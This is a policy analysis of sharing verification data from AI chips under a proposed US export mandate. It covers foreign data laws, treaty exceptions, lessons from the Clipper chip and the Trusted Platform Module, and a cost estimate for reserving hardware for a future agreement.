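Privacy laws mostly protect information about people, so they have little effect on a record that contains a chip's number and a company's address. Some newer laws also cover non-personal data. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to protect such data held in the EU from access by foreign governments if that access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. Data-localization laws require certain kinds of data to stay on servers inside a country. Many cover only sensitive sectors, so they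 are more likely to restrict records about chips in a ministry's data centre than records about chips in a commercial cloud.

Huizenga's June text addresses these conflicts but does not resolve them. In its draft rules, Commerce must explain how the mandate would work in countries with localization or privacy laws, and it must allow flexibility where those laws require a new approach. Commerce must also ask the public how companies should share information securely.

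Flexibility could mean allowing a verifier in Malaysia to keep the detailed records there and send BIS only the results. This would also suit a later agreement, because the United States would not already hold the records. But flexibility could also mean exempting a country's data centres from technical checks. A government might then pass a localization law to attract buyers who didn't want to be monitored. Commerce could prevent this by allowing changes to where records are kept but not to what must be verified about a chip.

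When data is shared for enforcement, governments can remove some conflicts by agreement. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act; Systems of Records* describes an existing arrangement of this kind, in which trade data is shared with foreign governments that have signed customs enforcement agreements with the department. But Malaysia's agreement to help catch smugglers would not give Washington permission to pass the data to Beijing, so an agreement on chip data would need a separate clause allowing that.

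China's rules are stricter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, regulators can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business. BIS agents can carry firearms and make arrests, so Chinese regulators could easily treat BIS as a law-enforcement body and require approval even if the owner consented to sharing the data.

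Sending the data to Nvidia first might avoid Article 36, but other Chinese rules require a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country. Regulators could decide that the locations of large AI data centres count as important data. However, Article 36 allows the authorities to approve requests under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. Beijing could therefore approve data sharing under an agreement it had signed while still refusing it for ordinary American export enforcement.

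### One record from Johor to Beijing

Suppose a Malaysian company owns chip number 4,211 in a data centre in Johor. Its record has four entries: the chip's identity, the site, the owner, and a check that it passed on 4 March 2029. By then the United States and China have an agreement that covers American-designed chips in other countries, and Chinese officials ask to see the record. It would pass through these gates:

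| Gate | What has to happen | Who can open it | Does it need legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to verifier | The owner agrees, and no Malaysian law keeps the data in the country | The owner, or the Malaysian government | Only if Malaysian law forbids the transfer |
| Verifier to BIS | Commerce requires the record for its register | The Secretary of Commerce | No, once the Chip Security Act is law |
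| Release from section 1761(h) | A national-interest determination, or a decision that the clause doesn't restrict confidential sharing | The Secretary or the president | No |
| Trade secrets law | Legal authority to disclose the record | Probably the same official, with the same determination | Probably not |
| Classification and case files | Officials remove or clear anything sensitive | The classifying agency, prosecutors or occasionally a judge | No |
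| Malaysia's interest in the data | Consent to pass the record to a third country | The Malaysian government | Usually not |
| BIS to Beijing | Both governments agree on how China will store and use the record | The two governments | Not necessarily, but a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent |

Officials could remove nearly all of these legal barriers if everyone cooperated. The Malaysian government has no veto under American law, but it could retaliate by forbidding local companies to send BIS any more records.

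Whether chip data can be shared depends on where the chip is. For a chip in Guizhou, Chinese law is the first barrier, and neither the owner nor the US government can lift it. BIS would have no record to share for a chip in Virginia, because the June text doesn't apply to chips in the United States. Only Congress could extend it to them with certainty. The lack of authority to collect data on American data centres is a much larger legal obstacle to mutual verification than the confidentiality of the data BIS would have.

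### Four ways through

| Route | What it makes easier | What it leaves in place | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at sale | The owner's objections and most trade-secret claims | Classification and the host country's laws | Commerce and exporters |
| Treaty exception in the mandate | Section 1761(h) and the trade secrets law | Foreign law, and classification unless Congress covers it | Congress |
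| Sharing only pass or fail | Commercial and privacy objections | The formal need for permission | Commerce and the other state |
| Attestations sent to both states | Most limits on what US officials may disclose | Foreign law and controls on unpublished technology | Manufacturers, owners and both governments |

**Consent at sale** could begin without new legislation, because Commerce can already attach conditions to export licences, including conditions on foreign buyers, and could add a clause on data sharing. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, which require licensees to identify downstream users, disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorized remote access. Experts consulted for the paper thought that similar conditions on chips for overseas data centres, such as approved locations and auditable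 compliance, were "quite doable".

The clause would need careful wording, because few buyers would let the US government send their records to any government it chose. Tang and Tran also warn that tighter customer checks raise counterintelligence concerns and can push countries towards their own chips. A narrower clause could permit sharing only with the verifiers of an agreement that the buyer's own government had joined or approved, which would also settle Malaysia's objection in advance. But a buyer can't waive its government's laws, and the clause would not cover chips sold without it.

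Congress has already written a treaty exception for the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare certain chemical plants and admit inspectors, so the United States had to hand over confidential business information. The U.S. law that carries out the convention exempts this information from freedom-of-information requests but requires the government to give it to the convention's Technical Secretariat or other member states as the convention provides. The Secretary of Commerce doesn't have to find each time that sharing is in the national interest.

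BIS administers part of this system, so it has experience with the safeguards. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*, governments can mark their declarations "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected", and other states must store them accordingly. The US government marks all facility information in its declarations as "protected". Inspectors must keep what they learn secret while employed and for five years afterwards. Under the US statute, current and former federal employees and Technical Secretariat staff can face up to five years in prison for wilfully disclosing this business information without authority. The maximum under the general trade secrets law is one year.

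Congress could write a similar exception for chips in one sentence, requiring Commerce to provide the records that an approved agreement calls for, under that agreement's confidentiality rules. Companies may object that they supplied the data to help catch smugglers, and opponents of the mandate would probably call the exception a plan to give China a map of American technology. Congress could partly answer that objection by requiring a separate vote on the agreement before the exception applies.

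**Sharing only pass or fail results** reveals much less, so permission would be easier to justify, but officials would still need it. A statement that one company's site holds no more than 10,000 chips could still count as confidential information about that company, and section 1761(h) covers information "obtained" in enforcement whether or not it is detailed.

Totals for a whole country would be even less sensitive, and arms export law offers a precedent for disclosing them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department withholds information from licence applications, but normally can't withhold the countries, types and quantities of weapons for which it issues licences. A similar rule for AI chips would let the Commerce Department publish how many it had licensed for Malaysia without naming a buyer. Chinese officials could compare that figure with Malaysia's own declaration,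 but they wouldn't learn where the chips were or whether they still worked.

**Sending attestations to both states** avoids the American confidentiality rules most completely. If chip number 4,211 sends its attestation directly to a Chinese verifier, no US official discloses anything, so neither section 1761(h) nor the general trade secrets law, which covers disclosures by federal employees, would apply to the Chinese copy. The owner and the Malaysian government would still have to agree, and Beijing would have to approve the same arrangement for chips in China. Unless the Chinese verifier is built from published information, Nvidia might need a licence to explain how it works.

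Direct attestations wouldn't show who owns a chip, so the two governments would still have to exchange some information from their registers. Direct attestation therefore works best together with a treaty exception.

Most of these legal choices are easy to reverse. If the final Chip Security Act has no treaty exception, Congress can add one when it passes the law that carries out an agreement, as it did for chemical weapons in 1998. It would probably need such a law anyway to cover chips in the United States. But buyers' consent to sharing is much harder to get later, because by then thousands of them may have installed their chips on the understanding that only BIS would see the records. Commerce could write the narrow sharing clause into new licences from the first day of the mandate, and the clause would take effect only if the buyer's government accepted an agreement.

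## How binding first choices are: earlier cases and the case for waiting

If most choices in a first mandate were as hard to revisit as buyers' consent, drafters would have a strong reason to prepare for an agreement now. Two earlier pieces of security hardware offer a test of whether they are. The Clipper chip failed within three years, while the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is in billions of computers. In both cases, distrust lasted long after engineers had abandoned or redesigned the hardware.

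### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed to encrypt telephone calls. Officials wanted companies to have strong encryption without losing the ability to wiretap criminals. The chip worked roughly like this:

1. Each chip left the factory with its own secret key. Two federal agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.
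2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation with an algorithm called Skipjack.
3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block of data for the police. It contained the chip's serial number, the call's key in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid, so that users couldn't just leave the block out.
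5. Police with legal authority could look up the serial number, obtain both halves of the chip's key, and use it to recover the call's key.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret until 1998, so outside cryptographers couldn't judge how strong it was. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try invented blocks until the chip accepted one. The caller would then have the government's encryption, but the police would find nothing usable in the block. In 1995 Yair Frankel and Moti Yung showed that a user could also attach one device's block to another device's messages.

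The Justice Department was the only significant buyer of phones that contained the chip. Privacy groups and senators from both parties objected to the escrow, and critics pointed out that the US government couldn't make foreign companies use the chip. Free software such as PGP offered strong encryption without escrow. The project had ended by 1996, although officials kept promoting escrow by offering looser export controls for software that included it.

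The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison between the Clipper chip and location checks. It argues that a location ping needs only a software update, can't read anyone's data, and would be run openly by companies instead of secretly by an agency. The fund is right on the main point, because the Clipper chip couldn't do its job unless the government held secret keys, while a landmark server needs only public ones. But the fund also writes that the act forbids backdoors. Huizenga's June text only avoids directing Commerce to require them, which is weaker than a ban.

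Some of the Clipper chip's problems could still recur. Its designers put a weak check into silicon, where nobody could patch it. Frankel and Yung's attack also resembles the copied-key problem, since both let one device pass as another. The chip mandate, like the Clipper chip, would bind American companies but not their foreign competitors. Buyers will find it harder to avoid the mandated chips than it was to avoid Clipper, because they can't download a substitute for a GPU, but it will get easier as Chinese chips improve.

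The Clipper chip is mixed evidence about lock-in. The hardware disappeared almost at once and left nothing to replace, but its reputation lasted much longer. Cryptographers who had criticised key escrow in 1997 published a new report against government access in 2015, and opponents of the Chip Security Act still cite the chip more than thirty years after its launch. Because so few people installed it, however, it provides little evidence about whether widely used hardware is hard to change.

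### The Trusted Platform Module and its Chinese counterpart

The TPM, which stores keys and signs reports about the software a computer has loaded, is a better test. The first version in general use appeared in 2003. Its successor, TPM 1.2, relied on one hash algorithm, SHA-1, throughout its design and required RSA for signatures and encryption.

Around 2005, cryptographers found how to produce two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash in about 2⁶³ steps instead of 2⁸⁰. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), began work on a version that would identify algorithms by label, so that engineers could add or withdraw one without rewriting the specification. Slides on the redesign, *Algorithm Agility Discussion on TPM 2.0 ECC Functionalities*, list a political reason as well as a technical one: "Nobody trusts anybody else's algorithms". The group announced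 TPM 2.0 in 2014, about nine years after the attack.

By then China had its own design. ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank, dates the break to 2007, when China's cryptography regulator began to treat TPMs as core encryption products, which foreign companies could not make or sell there. The Chinese alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), does a similar job with Chinese algorithms. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015) gives 2010 as the publication date of the signature algorithm SM2 and the hash SM3, and 2012 for the cipher SM4.

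TPM 2.0 accepts all three. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) refers readers to Chinese national standards for the details of SM2 and SM4. In 2015, China voted to approve TPM 2.0 as an international standard, along with the United States, Russia and 20 other countries, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015).

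The vote did not open the Chinese market. Five months later, Li and Liu, of a security testing laboratory in China, reported that it was still unlawful to sell or use foreign encryption products there, including TPM chips. In *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (2016), Shen, Zhang and colleagues presented the TPM as an earlier stage that Chinese technology had overtaken. They described an industry alliance of more than 180 members promoting the domestic approach.

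The two designs did move closer. The National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020) bases its commands on the international standard. For example, the Chinese module's startup command is TCM2_Startup, while TPM 2.0 uses TPM2_Startup. Huawei also joined the board of the Trusted Computing Group, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought China's recent handling of encryption departed from its habit of favouring domestic technology. But China still maintains its own trusted-computing standards. Digital Policy Alert's *National standard on information security technology* lists a July 2025 plan to revise the one for servers.

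Flexibility therefore came seven years after the split. It helped win China's vote and probably made the later convergence easier, but it did not make China rely on foreign chips.

Nor is it clear that a flexible TPM in 2003 would have prevented the split. China had required certification of encryption products since 1999, and it wanted a domestic industry. Its treatment of two other standards supports this reading:

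- *ZUC*, a Chinese cipher, won a place in the international standard for 4G phones. According to ECIPE, China's industry ministry still let it be known in 2012 that 4G equipment in China could use only domestic algorithms.
- *WAPI*, a Chinese system for securing Wi-Fi, lost an international vote. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) cites a count of 22% support for WAPI and 86% for its American rival. ECIPE reports that China has required WAPI in wireless equipment since 2009 anyway, under an unpublished rule.

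International acceptance and rejection led to much the same policy at home. A drafter in Washington shouldn't expect an open, flexible chip mechanism to persuade Beijing to buy American chips.

Mutual verification requires only that each side's verifier can read the other side's chips. The TPM's history is more encouraging here. Because the two countries' designs use similar commands and label their algorithms, engineers can write one verifier for both, although neither country has adopted the other's hardware. If each reply from an AI chip identified its signature method, negotiators would have the same chance of getting a verifier that works on both sides' chips.

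The details of Chinese law may also affect where a mechanism should go. The ban that Li and Liu described covered products whose core function was encryption, but not software or firmware. Under a similar rule, a separate security module beside an AI chip could be illegal in China while the same function in the chip's firmware was allowed.

#### Germany's objection to flexibility

Germany's standards body, DIN (2014), asked in October 2014 for the TPM 2.0 proposal to be withdrawn, and the Trusted Computing Group did not list Germany among the countries that approved it. DIN complained that so many different chips could now comply with the standard that compliance no longer guaranteed much. Direct anonymous attestation, which hides which chip has signed, had become optional, and the specification set no minimum key length. Owners could not switch the module off completely and did not control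 all of its keys, so DIN feared that German government computers could come under "alien control".

The specification that let China choose its own algorithms also let manufacturers leave out privacy protections, which is a warning for anyone who wants a mandate to leave room for later needs. DIN proposed to remedy this with a set of profiles for particular kinds of computer, at least one of which would restore the old guarantees. A chip mandate could likewise leave the algorithms open but fix a few protections, such as the owner's right to see what a chip reports.

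### How strong the lock-in is

AI chips may be quicker to change than the TPM, whose redesign took nine years. Much of that time went into getting many companies to agree on a specification, and only a handful of companies design leading AI chips.

Installed hardware slowed the TPM's replacement. The old standard, ISO/IEC (2009), remained available through 2025 so that users could finish work based on it, and a later profile of TPM 2.0 for PCs still required SHA-1. AI chips turn over much faster. At recent growth rates, a new design could supply 90% of computing capacity within about 2.5 to 3.5 years of its first sales.

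Suppliers' investment in a report format could outlast the chips. Once Nvidia, its resellers and BIS auditors have built their procedures around one format, each has a reason to resist switching to another. But the cost of switching is mostly in software and training, so a government determined to switch could pay for it.

A successful mandate would set a legal precedent by showing that export law can put a checking mechanism on millions of chips. That precedent would help a later government that wanted better checks for an agreement, but it would help one that wanted a kill switch just as much. Foreign buyers know this, so a drafter who wants to keep their cooperation has to write limits into the first law.

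Distrust is the hardest of these to reverse. Beijing questioned Nvidia about tracking in its H20 chips before any mandate existed, and the Clipper chip shows how long such distrust can last. If a company had shipped chips with an undisclosed function, replacing them with new chips from the same company would not remove the suspicion.

However, an agreement might need new hardware whatever the first mandate requires. Scher and Thiergart expect remote location checks under a treaty to involve newly made chips or a second processor added to old ones, probably with better protection against tampering. If rivals would insist on jointly designed hardware, a drafter who chooses the wrong firmware in 2027 can't prevent them from using it.

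How much the first choices matter therefore depends largely on when an agreement comes. If a crisis led to talks in 2029, negotiators would have to work with chips sold in the previous two or three years. If talks began in 2036, those chips would be a tiny share of the total, and the first mandate would matter mainly through its reputation, its legal limits and the habits of the people who ran it. Hardware choices seem to bind for roughly one generation of chips, a much shorter time than choices that damage trust.

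### What unused hardware might be worth

Reserving hardware for an agreement that may never happen is like buying an option, where the buyer pays a little now for the right to do something later. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose designers add a feature that costs $50 a chip to 5 million chips, at a total cost of $250 million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that an agreement will use it. The feature breaks even if

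value of use = (chips × cost per chip) / chance of use = $250 million / 0.05 = $5 billion

The value of use is the gain over what the parties would have done without the feature, such as retrofitting the chips or monitoring them from outside, and it comes to $1,000 a chip. If the parties would otherwise have switched the chips off until inspectors had something better, and each chip could earn $2 an hour, the owners would lose $240 million a day. The feature would then pay for itself by avoiding three weeks of shutdown.

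The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row changes only one of them:

| Change to the example | Value of use needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | $5 billion |
| The feature costs $5 a chip | $0.5 billion |
| Buyers would pay $20 a chip for it anyway | $3 billion |
| The benefit comes six years later, discounted at 5% a year | $6.7 billion |
| Only 40% of agreements that wanted the feature could use it as built | $12.5 billion |
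| The chance of use is 1% | $25 billion |
| Suspicious buyers cancel 1% of orders, at $50,000 a chip | Up to $55 billion |

If the feature worries buyers, lost sales could easily cost much more than the part itself. Cancelling 1% of orders would remove $2.5 billion in revenue, ten times what the feature costs. The loss in profit would be smaller than the loss in revenue, so $55 billion is an upper limit.

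The 1% row also shows why designers might wait. If they don't reserve the hardware now, they could still add it to the next generation. By waiting, they give up only the chance that an agreement will need these particular chips. If that chance is 1% rather than 5%, the feature has to be five times as valuable to justify reserving the hardware now. Designers who wait also learn more about what an agreement would measure, so the feature is more likely to fit.

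Waiting therefore makes most sense for expensive components with a narrow use. It makes much less sense for a blank slot for a second signing key, which would cost very little and suit almost any agreement. Research is also relatively cheap. IFP's proposed programme on tamper-resistant hardware would cost about $30 million, less than an eighth of the cost of the reserve in the example, and would help designers decide whether the reserve was worth buying.

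The calculation leaves out who pays. Chip companies and their customers would pay the $250 million, while everyone would benefit from a working agreement. A company could therefore reasonably refuse to add a feature that was worth having for the world as a whole.

### One task at a time

Some supporters of chip security would keep treaties out of the first mandate. The CAIS Action Fund defends the Chip Security Act by saying that it verifies "where chips are, not what they compute". A single-purpose mandate is easier to test, and it would avoid much of the suspicion that could arise if the mandate left room for compute accounting. Trade associations already say that location checks need validation at global scale before the law can require them, and that objection would be stronger against a protected operation counter.

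Delay also gives smugglers more time. The fund uses an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. At that rate, if a dispute over treaty features delayed the mandate by six months, as many as 70,000 more could get through, though the checks wouldn't have stopped all of them.

The history of the TPM gives this view some support. Its designers could not have known in 2003 which algorithms would prove weak or which countries would want their own. A committee that tried to anticipate an AI treaty now would probably make similar mistakes. DIN's complaint also shows how a design that tries to suit everyone can lose protections that mattered to some users.

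These are good reasons to keep treaty functions out of the binding requirement, but weaker reasons to ignore treaties while drafting it. A sentence barring governments from holding private keys adds no function to the chip and gives the industry nothing to validate. A published protocol makes the location check easier to test for its original purpose. Labelling algorithms is useful even if no rival ever reads the labels, because cryptographers may break an algorithm, as they did with SHA-1.

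Features that need new silicon can follow a separate schedule. Scher and Thiergart list flexHEG and data centres that both sides trust among the projects that have to start early, but neither has to start as part of an export rule. Governments could pay for prototypes while Commerce enforces a simple location check, so a failed prototype would not affect the mandate. If the prototypes work, designers will have a tested component to consider for the next generation of chips, and rivals will have had time to examine it before they are asked to rely on it.
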